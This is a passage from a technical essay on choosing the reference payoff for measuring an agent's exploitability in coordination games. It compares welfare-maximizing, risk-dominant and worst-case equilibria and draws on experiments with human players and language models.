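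Stastny and colleagues consider several welfare functions. The *utilitarian* function adds the two players' payoffs, the *egalitarian* function takes the lower payoff, and the *Nash* function multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which is 0 here.

| Equilibrium | Row, Column | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| SS | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
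| Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Mixed | 1.33, 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Each welfare function selects a different equilibrium. A coin that lands on BB with probability *t* gives a product of (2 + 2*t*)(2 − *t*), which is highest when the coin is fair (*t* = 1/2). Without a shared coin, BB and SS have the same product, so Column's reference payoff could be 1 or 2.

Against a best responder, who copies any agent that always makes the same move, the scores are:

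| Agent | Earns | Score under sum (BB) | Score under product (coin toss) | Score under minimum (SS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, always B | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Row, always S | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Column, always B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Column, always S | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

A column player that always plays B thus has an exploitability of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how the evaluator defines welfare. With SS as the reference, this agent fits the ordinary meaning of "exploited" quite well, because it loses 1 while Row gains 2. But one could equally say that it did its part in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Baumann describes the same difficulty among the agents themselves, since one agent may see unfair exploitation in an outcome that another considers fair and cooperative.

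In the table, an agent that always insists on its own favorite (B as Row, S as Column) never has a positive score under any of the three functions, because a best responder gives in to it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round of a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, while human players typically take turns. Two such agents playing each other would choose B and S and earn nothing. A high-welfare reference doesn't penalize missed cooperation if the test opponent always prevents it.

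Welfare functions can still rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues give an example of a game with one equilibrium that pays Row 15 and Column 10, and another that pays Row 1 and Column 11. Column prefers the second, but its payoffs have a lower sum, minimum and product, and no impartial welfare function would select it.

### Why symmetric benchmarks hide the problem

In the symmetric concert game from the previous section, a fair coin toss between the two equilibria gives both players 2.5. This outcome has the highest minimum payoff and the highest product of payoffs, and no other outcome has a total above its 5. Stastny and colleagues conclude that players who can share a coin toss have no reason to disagree about fairness in such a game, so the researchers concentrate on asymmetric games.

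*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, all built on symmetric two-by-two games to separate strategic problems from differences in power or information between the roles. Its main results use only the sum, because the sum, the minimum and the product selected the same outcomes in 90% of scenarios, including every scenario outside Chicken. That is reasonable for these games, but the agreement is partly a result of their symmetry, so it doesn't show that the choice of welfare function rarely matters in general.

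The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all scenarios, including 57% of Stag Hunts and 47% of Battle of the Sexes games (another name for the concert game). That outcome need not be an equilibrium, so these figures don't exactly measure how often the models reached the welfare-maximizing equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the benchmark's target is mutual cooperation, which would set the standard at 3 with Affonso's payoffs, while the only equilibrium gives *R* = 1.

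Choosing the equilibrium with the highest welfare can leave the reference payoff ambiguous even in a symmetric game such as Chicken. In the version from the first section, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 1. The two equilibria in which one driver swerves therefore tie for the highest sum of payoffs, at 0, and the agent's *R* could be 1 or −1. If welfare is instead the minimum payoff, the reference is the mixed equilibrium, which pays each driver −0.1, or, if available, a coin toss that decides who swerves, which pays each driver 0 on average. An agent that always swerves earns −1 against a best responder, so its exploitability is 2 or 0 under the sum, 0.9 under the minimum without a coin toss, and 1 under the minimum with one.

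### Payoff units

The sum and the minimum both compare one player's payoffs with another's, which requires a common unit that game theory doesn't supply. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by 3 leaves the equilibria unchanged, but in the asymmetric concert game the payoffs become 4 and 3 at BB, and 2 and 6 at SS. The totals are now 7 and 8, so the sum selects SS instead of BB. Without a shared coin, the minimum also switches, from SS to BB, because the lower payoffs are now 3 at BB and 2 at SS.

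The switch happens at a multiplier of 2, where BB gives payoffs of 4 and 2 and SS gives 2 and 4. The game is then symmetric, and the two equilibria tie under both functions. Increasing the multiplier from 1 to 3 raises the always-B column player's exploitability under the sum from 0 to 3 in the new units, or 1 in the old ones, even though its play hasn't changed.

The product still selects the fair coin, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 multiplies every product by 3. Stastny and colleagues list one other common rule that is unaffected by such rescaling, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. The fair coin gives Row 3 of a possible 4 and Column 1.5 of a possible 2, or 75% each, so this rule selects it too.

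The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both ignore units, but they don't agree in general. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the division of a pie between two agents with different attitudes to risk. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both a utility of 0.618, and the risk-neutral agent gets a smaller share than under the Nash solution. That figure is consistent with the other agent's utility being the square root of its share, in which case the Nash solution would give the risk-neutral agent 2/3. An evaluator who insists on a rule that ignores units must therefore still choose between rules with different drawbacks. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution an irrelevant alternative can change the outcome, and under the Nash solution a player can end up worse off when the available payoffs improve.

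Another idea is to rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. In the concert game, the total then no longer depends on units, but BB, SS and every coin toss between them tie at 1.5. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which considers how agents might find a compromise, argues against adding normalized utilities. It favors choosing a compromise directly and suggests that the Nash solution may be a natural point for the parties to converge on.

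Summing payoffs is easier to defend when they share a unit, such as money or points that the evaluator values equally for everyone. But if the payoffs are numbers that someone assigned to represent each player's preferences, a welfare reference based on the sum depends partly on the scale chosen for each player.

### What happens when agents follow different rules

Stastny and colleagues mainly wanted to know what goes wrong when companies train agents separately, each with its own idea of a fair outcome. They trained agents on repeated games and compared self-play with cross-play. One of their algorithms, based on tit-for-tat, learned a cooperative policy that maximized a chosen welfare function and a second policy that punished partners for deviating from the first. For some agents the welfare function was the sum of the players' payoffs, and for others it penalized inequality. Another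 algorithm had no explicit welfare function and accounted for how its partner would learn.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when agents with the same welfare function were paired, and sharply when their functions differed. Some agents trained to maximize the sum of payoffs in the repeated concert game settled on the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them.

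To score these pairs without committing to one welfare function, they used the best result over the whole set *W* of functions in the experiment:

normalized score = the highest, over all *w* in *W*, of (*w*(play) − *w*(disagreement)) / (highest possible *w* − *w*(disagreement)).

If the two welfare functions are the sum and the minimum of the players' payoffs, BB scores 5/5 = 1 in the concert game, SS scores 2/2 = 1, and failing to coordinate scores 0. In an asymmetric version of the coin game, two agents that maximized the sum scored 0.82 on average, but an agent that maximized the sum scored 0.12 with a partner that penalized inequality.

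This is a good way to check whether a pair of agents cooperated by some reasonable standard. It doesn't replace *R*, because it describes the pair, not the individual. For example, Column earns 1 at BB and 2 at SS, but the normalized score is 1 in both cases.

The researchers then built agents that could switch welfare functions when a partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination failed only if the two agents had no function in common. In the coin game, a sum-maximizing agent scored 0.12 with a partner that accepted only an inequality-limiting function and 0.69 with a flexible partner. However, an agent that accepts either function ends up following the only one an inflexible partner accepts, so the partner gets its preferred equilibrium.

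Whether this makes the flexible agent exploitable again depends on the reference, so an evaluator who chooses the sum or the minimum as the welfare function takes a side in the disagreement that the agent was trying to settle. If the agent is the row player in the one-shot concert game and gives in to a partner that insists on SS, it earns 2, and its exploitability is 2 under the sum and 0 under the minimum. If it is the column player and gives in to a partner that insists on BB, it earns 1, and its exploitability is 0 under the sum and 1 under the minimum.

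If an agent insists on one equilibrium while its partner plays another, it cannot earn more than it would at its partner's equilibrium. It is the only player deviating from that equilibrium, and a lone deviation never raises the deviator's payoff. Its exploitability is therefore never negative when the partner's equilibrium is the reference. For example, if Row insists on BB and Column on SS, both earn 0, and Row's exploitability is 2 with SS as the reference and 4 with BB.

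### Later work on competing equilibria

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) looked for a way to limit players' losses without requiring them to agree on a welfare function first. The players are computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If each assistant insists on the slot it prefers, they don't meet and both get 0. Programs that can renegotiate would move to the third slot instead.

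The paper assumes, among other things, that players believe nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, it proves that each player expects to do at least as well with a program that guarantees it the least it would get in any efficient outcome. In the asymmetric concert game, that minimum is 2 for Row and 1 for Column. The guarantee protects both players from the worst failures but doesn't determine how to divide what is left over.

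*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) created a similar conflict in a version of the board game Diplomacy. On a small board where two players border the same neutral province, each player gets the province in a different efficient equilibrium, so researchers can study whether agents agree on one.

More recent experiments with language models show that different welfare functions can favor different outcomes in practice. In a negotiation study, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of these equal splits coincided with a suboptimal outcome, because the agents' projects had different needs and an unequal split would have been jointly better. Equal amounts of a resource don't necessarily give equal payoffs, so the agents weren't quite following the minimum rule. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) compared models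 as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. Claude came close to the highest possible total surplus in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. But many of Claude's agreements were lopsided, and both models reached deals that were efficient and fairly even in around 8% of tasks. Claude therefore did better on total surplus, but the two models were about equal when the split also had to be fairly even.

### Tolerating small incentives to deviate

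The welfare reference also depends on how strictly the evaluator defines an equilibrium. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) study how much total welfare players could reach if each could have a small incentive to deviate, which they call the exploitability-welfare frontier. Like Ganzfried, they use "exploitability" to mean the largest gain from deviating alone, but "tolerated gain" is a less confusing name here. They work with coarse correlated equilibria, so the players may share a signal.

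Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If no gain from deviating is tolerated, both players must defect, for a total of 0.4. If a coin toss instead decides which player cooperates and which defects, each gets 0.5 on average. A player who always defected would get 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6. Each player could therefore gain 0.1 by deviating, and tolerating that gain raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0. Mutual cooperation gives the maximum total of 1.2, but it requires a tolerance of 0.4 because either player could gain that much by defecting.

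| Tolerated gain | Highest total welfare | *R* for each player | Exploitability of always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The choice of reference is open to dispute even in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Always-defect earns 0.2 against a best responder in every row, but with a tolerance of 0.1 it goes from unexploitable to losing more than half of *R*.

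Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier never falls as the tolerance grows, and that it is concave and piecewise linear. Welfare therefore rises fastest when the tolerance is small. In this game, each 0.01 of tolerance adds 0.06 to the total, and so 0.03 to *R*, until the tolerance reaches 0.1. After that, each 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to the total. In other games, the initial slope can be arbitrarily steep. The slope matters even to evaluators who don't want to relax the definition, because programs that compute equilibria usually stop at an approximate one, and finding the exact best one can be intractable in large games. If the program maximizes welfare among approximate equilibria, a small numerical tolerance can noticeably raise *R*.

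The Stag Hunt doesn't have this problem because its best equilibrium has the highest total payoff of any outcome. The frontier is therefore flat, and *R* is 4 at any tolerance. The frontier is also flat in the asymmetric concert game when welfare is the sum of payoffs, because BB has the highest total.

### Payoff dominance with a cautious fallback

An evaluator could use payoff dominance where it gives an answer and something else where it doesn't. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, did this for a study of how information about payoffs influences a model's choices. They gave four language models all 144 distinct two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, with payoffs from 1 to 4. To compare choices across games, they needed one "canonical" action in each. Their rule picks

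1. the player's dominant action, if there is one;
2. otherwise, the player's action in the only pure-strategy equilibrium;
3. otherwise, the action in the payoff-dominant equilibrium, if one of two equilibria is better for both players;
4. otherwise, the maximin action, which has the best worst-case payoff.

The first two steps are enough for the 108 games with only one pure equilibrium. Payoff dominance decides 9 more, and the maximin action decides the remaining 27. In 9 of those 27, the players prefer different equilibria, and the other 18 resemble matching pennies and have no pure equilibrium. The rule needs no welfare function because it uses the maximin action, instead of selecting an equilibrium, in the games where welfare functions might disagree.

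Consider a concert game in which BB gives Row 4 and Column 3, and SS gives Row 3 and Column 4. If Row plays B and Column plays S, each gets 2. If Row plays S and Column plays B, each gets 1. Row's maximin action is B, since its worst payoff is then 2 instead of 1, and Column's is S for the same reason. If both players choose their maximin actions, they miss both pure equilibria and get 2 each. If an evaluator used that guaranteed 2 as *R*, the standard would be below every equilibrium payoff. It would also be below the 2.5 that Row could guarantee by randomizing equally between its moves.

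Ferraz and colleagues don't use their rule to measure exploitability, and they report coordination separately. The models chose the canonical action 71–89% of the time. But in the 18 games with two pure equilibria, three of the four models reached an equilibrium in only 17–33% of matched pairings. The fourth, the reasoning model GPT-OSS, reached one in 44–56%, similar to the 47–53% implied by human choices in the same games.

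The three weaker coordinators mostly chose the action with the higher average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs from 1 to 4, the two actions tie on that measure, since stag yields 4 or 1 and hare yields 3 or 2. The scoring rule still treats stag as canonical and hare as a departure, because both players prefer the stag equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, hare is the better choice against a random opponent, averaging 2.5 to stag's 2, but a high-welfare reference would still penalize the agent by 2 for choosing it.

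## What happens when the reference is the risk-dominant equilibrium?

Aiming for the equilibrium with the highest welfare can be risky, as in the Stag Hunt. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer to aim for when a player is unsure what the other will do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed it in a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria.

The definition covers two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone from either one earns less. The **risk-dominant** equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium (earning 3 instead of 4) and 2 at the hare equilibrium (earning 0 instead of 2). The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant and *R* = 2.

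In a symmetric game, we can make the same comparison in terms of beliefs. As in the mixed-equilibrium calculation, stag is the better reply only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3. This threshold is the loss from leaving hare divided by the sum of the two losses, 2/(2 + 1). *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experiment with human players, uses the term "basin" for the range of beliefs that favor stag. Stag is risk-dominant if its basin covers more than half of the range of beliefs, but here it covers only a third.

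Like the Nash solution, risk dominance doesn't depend on payoff units. But the products of the losses it compares can tie. In the asymmetric concert game, they are 4 × 1 for BB and 2 × 2 for SS. They also tie in the symmetric concert game and in Chicken, so in all three games an evaluator would need another rule to choose the reference.

### Why cautious agents look robust

With *R* = 2, always-hare has an exploitability of 0 against both test opponents and against a copy of itself, even though both copies would earn more by hunting stag. This reference is fine for testing whether an opponent can push an agent below a safe outcome, but the score doesn't measure missed cooperation.

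*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents trained with different degrees of risk aversion. In a multi-round stag hunt, the most cautious pairs settled on hare and earned a team return of about 20, while bolder pairs settled on stag and earned about 60. Under perturbations to the partner's behavior, the cautious agents kept a high share of their return and the bolder ones lost much of theirs. The cautious agents look robust by this standard partly because they started from a lower return.

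The paper calls hare risk-dominant, but under its payoffs neither equilibrium is. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hunting hare, whatever the other player does. A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2, so the product of the two players' deviation losses is the same for both equilibria, and *R* could be 4 or 2.

Playing the risk-dominant move isn't always safe, either. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives a symmetric game in which two players earn 4 each if both choose the first move and 3 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player on the first move gets 0 and the other gets 2. The second move is risk-dominant because a player loses 3 by deviating alone when both choose it, compared with 2 when both choose the first, so *R* = 3. An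 agent that always plays the second move earns 3 against a best responder but only 2 against a hostile opponent, so its exploitability is 1.

### The axioms behind risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten showed that risk dominance follows from three requirements for two-by-two games with two strict equilibria:

1. Renaming the players or moves, or changing the units of a player's payoffs, must not affect the selection.
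2. The selection must depend only on which moves are best replies to which beliefs.
3. If an equilibrium is selected, raising a player's payoff there must not make the other equilibrium the selected one. If the two were tied, it must break the tie in favor of the improved one.

Under the second requirement, we can subtract a constant from a player's payoffs whenever the partner makes a particular move. This changes the payoffs of both the player's options equally, so the better reply stays the same. With suitable constants, every mismatch gives a payoff of 0, and each equilibrium gives each player what that player would lose by deviating. We write these losses as *u*₁ and *u*₂ at the first equilibrium, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ at the second.

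Dividing player 1's payoffs by *v*₁ and player 2's by *u*₂ makes the first equilibrium pay (*u*₁/*v*₁, 1) and the second pay (1, *v*₂/*u*₂). If *u*₁*u*₂ = *v*₁*v*₂, the two fractions are equal and the equilibria are mirror images, so the first requirement rules out preferring either. If *u*₁*u*₂ is larger, the first equilibrium pays player 1 more than it would in a tie, so the third requirement selects it, which gives the product rule.

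The second requirement is the controversial one for measuring exploitability. In the Stag Hunt, it permits subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag. Suppose, for example, that stag hunters trample their partner's crops and do 3 points of damage:

| | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

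Hare is still risk-dominant and still the better reply unless the partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3, but both players now prefer the hare equilibrium. A pair of hare hunters scores 0 in both games, although each missed out on 2 points in the original game and gets the best possible outcome in this one.

If the damage is *d* instead of 3, always-stag earns 4 − *d* against a best responder and scores *d* − 2, while always-hare scores 0 for any *d*. The stag equilibrium is better for both players if *d* is below 2 and worse if it is above 2, but risk dominance selects the same equilibrium either way. Ignoring *d* makes sense for predicting play, because a hunter cannot avoid the damage by changing their own move, but it makes less sense for judging whether a pair has lost anything.

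Harsanyi and Selten's full theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so it selected stag in the Stag Hunt. Harsanyi dropped that priority in 1995.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a different argument in 1993, using what they called global games. In these games, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose that hunting hare carries a cost *c*, which can be negative, and each hunter sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Hunting hare then earns 3 − *c* if the partner hunts stag and 2 − *c* if the partner hunts hare. The argument runs as follows:

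1. If *c* is above 2, stag is better whatever the partner does. If *c* is below −1, hare is.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just under 2 thinks there is about an even chance that the partner's estimate is higher. The partner therefore hunts stag at least about half the time. Stag earns about 2 or more on average, and hare earns only about 0.5 at even odds, so this hunter also chooses stag.
3. Hunters with slightly lower estimates can now reason in the same way. The range of estimates that lead to stag keeps growing until, at even odds, the two moves earn the same: 2 = 2.5 − *c*, or *c* = 0.5.
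4. The same reasoning from the other end extends the range for hare upward from −1 to 0.5.

Hunters therefore choose hare when their estimate of *c* is below 0.5. In the original Stag Hunt *c* is 0, so they hunt hare, even if their estimates are only slightly off and both can see that hunting stag together would give them a higher payoff.

The argument works only if the errors are private and, for each move, some possible payoffs would make it the better one whatever the partner does. If both hunters see the same accurate announcement of the payoffs, the chain of reasoning never starts and both equilibria survive. Two copies of a language model that read the same payoff table are in roughly this situation, so global games give little reason to expect them to hunt hare.

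### Mistakes in a large population

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published an evolutionary argument, and Peyton Young published a related one. Suppose 100 hunters repeatedly play the Stag Hunt with one another. In each round, every hunter chooses the best reply to the population's previous moves, but makes a mistake with small probability ε. For simplicity, hunters count their own previous move as part of the population's.

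If everyone hunts stag, 34 simultaneous mistakes bring the share of stag hunters below 2/3, and everyone then switches to hare. Switching back takes 67 simultaneous mistakes. The probabilities of these switches are roughly proportional to ε³⁴ and ε⁶⁷, so the population is far less likely to leave hare than to leave stag. As ε approaches 0, the population spends almost all of its time at the hare equilibrium in the long run.

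The long run can take extremely long to arrive. If ε is 1%, the chance of 34 mistakes in one round is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, so a population that starts at stag will in practice stay there. The result also depends on how players adjust. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the population can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium if players imitate whoever earned the most.

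*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* proves that, in large populations playing games like its example, sufficiently risk-seeking agents end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while sufficiently risk-averse agents end up at the equilibrium whose move has the better worst-case payoff. An evaluator who uses the long-run equilibrium as the reference might therefore need a different *R* for risk-seeking populations than for risk-averse ones, even though the payoffs are the same.

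### More players and more moves

The different justifications agree in two-by-two games but can come apart in larger ones. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, use a Stag Hunt with four players. Everyone earns 10 if all four hunt stag. Otherwise stag hunters get 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. With only two players, these payoffs would make stag risk-dominant, because it would be the better reply whenever the partner hunted stag with probability above 0.3. With four players, the answer depends on how one extends the definition:

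| Extension | Calculation | Selects | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four players' losses | 7⁴ for stag, 3⁴ for hare | Stag | 10 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's general procedure | Stag earns 3.43, hare 3 | Stag | 10 |
| Treat each other player as a coin toss | Stag earns 1.25, hare 3 | Hare | 3 |
| Global games | Stag earns 2.5, hare 3 | Hare | 3 |

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure starts with a player who thinks the others will either all hunt stag or all hunt hare, and who considers every probability that they all hunt stag equally likely. Such a player hunts stag if that probability is above 0.3, so they hunt stag 70% of the time. Against three others who each hunt stag 70% of the time, stag earns 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43 on average. In the global-games version, a player on the borderline between stag and hare considers every number of stag hunters among the other three, from none to all, equally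 likely, so stag succeeds a quarter of the time.

Extra moves cause trouble even with two players:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 |

The equilibrium at C has a larger product of losses than A or B when compared with each separately, and it also pays both players the most. Yet the evolutionary model selects B. Moving a population from B to C requires two-fifths of the players to play C by mistake. Moving it from C to B requires only three-eighths to play A by mistake, because B earns 5 against A while C earns nothing. *R* is therefore 8 if the evaluator compares equilibria two at a time and 7 under the evolutionary model.

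### Which equilibrium people reach

Human players don't always end up at the safe equilibrium. In the classic experiment, published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people play a minimum-effort game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and 7 pays everyone the most. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort soon fell to 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

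Group size explains much of this difference. In a pair, raising effort is worthwhile if the partner is more likely than not to do the same, so all the equilibria are equally risky. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, raising effort is worthwhile only if each of the others does so with probability above 95%.

Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim later combined data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one of their own. People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to do so. The size of stag's basin was a better guide, and larger basins led to more stag hunting. Reasoning about the partner may help explain why some people hunt stag even when it isn't risk-dominant. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* shows that a model in which players weigh the benefits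 of thinking further ahead against the effort can support the stag equilibrium for some basins below one-half.

### Which equilibrium language models reach

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models in the four-player game with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0 did not cooperate without messages, but reached 96.7% cooperation when each could first broadcast a single word. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern. The messages were not binding and did not affect payoffs, so no version of risk dominance based on payoffs alone could predict both results.

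El Mir and colleagues ran 20 five-round trials of the game with messages, using a different model for each of the four roles. All four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. This rate changed greatly with small differences in the instructions. When agents could see only their two neighbors' messages and the prompt told them so, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents and also removed the number of players from the prompt, all four hunted stag in every round.

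The researchers also replaced one agent with an adversary that always announced it would hunt stag and then hunted hare. The other agents still hunted stag half the time and earned 1.5 per round on average, so their exploitability is 1.5 if *R* is 3 and 8.5 if *R* is 10. Models that usually switched to hare permanently after a betrayal earned 2.42, so with *R* = 3 their exploitability is only 0.58 and they look almost unexploitable. Models that kept trying to cooperate earned 0.45, which gives them an exploitability of 2.55 with the same *R*.

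*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested newer models on a less abstract problem. Each of two agents could either do its own task for a reward or pay to look up a hazard in the other agent's case and warn it. In a simplified version where looking up the hazard costs 0.10 and warnings always work, both agents earn 0.55 if they both look up the hazard and 0.35 if they both do their own task. If only one looks up the hazard, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Doing one's own task is risk-dominant by a wide margin, because an agent that leaves that equilibrium alone loses 0.45, while one that leaves the other equilibrium alone loses 0.05. An agent should look up the hazard only if the probability that its partner will do the same is above 90%. Two agents that never look up the hazard each score 0 with the risk-dominant reference and 0.20 with the payoff-dominant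 one.

The models behaved very differently in the full game. Even when looking up the hazard was free, the agent's own task was still risk-dominant, with a threshold of 70%. But Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the hazard every time, Muse Spark 1.1 in 77% of cases, Fable 5 in 56% and Nemotron-3 Ultra in 49%. When looking it up reduced the payoff by 0.15, an agent could at best break even by doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol still looked it up 99% of the time, and Fable 5 only 6%.

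Some models may not have been trying to maximize the payoffs in the table. In a separate test with scripted partners, Malenfant found that Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it had correctly answered every question about the payoffs. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to preventing the other agent's unsafe choice. If a model values its partner's safety, the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stated payoffs may not be the one for the game it is playing.

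Language models also did better than human groups usually do in a minimum-effort game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in simulations with ten players and five rounds. Players chose efforts from 0 to 10 and earned twice the lowest effort minus their own. Effort 0 is the risk-dominant choice, since raising effort increases a player's expected payoff only if each of the nine others also raises theirs with probability above about 93%. Yet 64% of play was close to the efficient outcome, in which everyone chooses 10. The paper puts average human effort in such games at about 3 to 4 after five to ten rounds. If everyone chose 4, each player would earn 4. Exploitability would then be −4 measured against the risk-dominant equilibrium and 6 measured against the efficient one.

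Other recent results are weaker evidence about risk dominance. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, found that uncorrupted groups drawn from seven models earned close to the maximum of 4 in a stag hunt. But agents were prompted to help the group reach the "best equilibrium", and later agents could see what earlier ones had chosen. With two players, the payoffs also make the equilibria equally risky. Affonso reports coordination rates of 62% to 85% across models, but these pool six games and count any matching choices as coordination, so two players who both hunt hare count as much as two who both hunt stag.

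### Is a prediction of play a good standard for a loss?

A correct prediction that players will hunt hare would show that an agent earning 2 did about as well as others in its position, but not that players lose nothing by hunting hare. An evaluator may want to know how the agent compares with others, especially if it will meet strangers it cannot communicate with. But data on actual play would then be a better standard than a theory of it. In El Mir and colleagues' baseline, agents earned 8.0 per round on average, while the candidates for a risk-dominant *R* were 3 and 10.

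The reference also fits poorly with a best-responding test opponent. Hunting hare is sensible when a player doesn't know what the partner will do, but hunting stag carries no risk against a best responder. Always-hare still gets a score of 0, even though its caution is unnecessary against this opponent.

Stag is dangerous against a hostile opponent in the Stag Hunt, but the risk-dominant *R* there equals the security value, so the evaluator could use the security value instead. The two standards differ in the game where matching pays 4 or 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium pays 3, but a player can guarantee at most 2.4, by choosing the first move a fifth of the time. With the risk-dominant reference, every agent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.6 against a hostile opponent.

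## What happens when the reference is the worst or the nearest equilibrium?

In the game where matching pays 4 or 3, an evaluator who wants a standard that an agent can always meet could use the lowest equilibrium payoff, which is the 2.4 that each player gets at the mixed equilibrium. One could call this a worst-case reference, but the phrase is ambiguous, because an equilibrium can be the worst in at least three senses:

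- The **own-worst equilibrium** pays the agent's role least. It gives the lowest *R*, and so the lowest exploitability score.
- The welfare-worst equilibrium has the lowest welfare, for example the lowest total payoff, so it is the worst for the players as a group.
- The **own-best equilibrium** pays the agent's role most. It gives the highest *R*, so it makes the agent's score as bad as any equilibrium can.

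In the Stag Hunt, the hare equilibrium is the worst for both the agent and the pair. In Chicken, each of the three senses gives a different equilibrium.

### Four reference payoffs in one game of Chicken

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use a version of Chicken with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player can yield or dare:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent dares |
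|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Agent dares** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one player dares and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields a third of the time and earns 1/3. If a fair coin toss decides who yields, each player earns 0.625 on average.

An agent that always yields earns 0.25 against both test opponents, because both dare against it. If an agent always dares, a best responder yields to it, while a hostile opponent crashes into it.

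| Agent | Test opponent | Earns | Own-best (*R* = 1) | Coin toss (*R* = 0.625) | Mixed (*R* = 0.333) | Own-worst (*R* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Either | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Always dare | Best-responding | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.667 | −0.75 |
| Always dare | Hostile | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

The yielding agent thus loses three-quarters of *R* by one standard and nothing by another.

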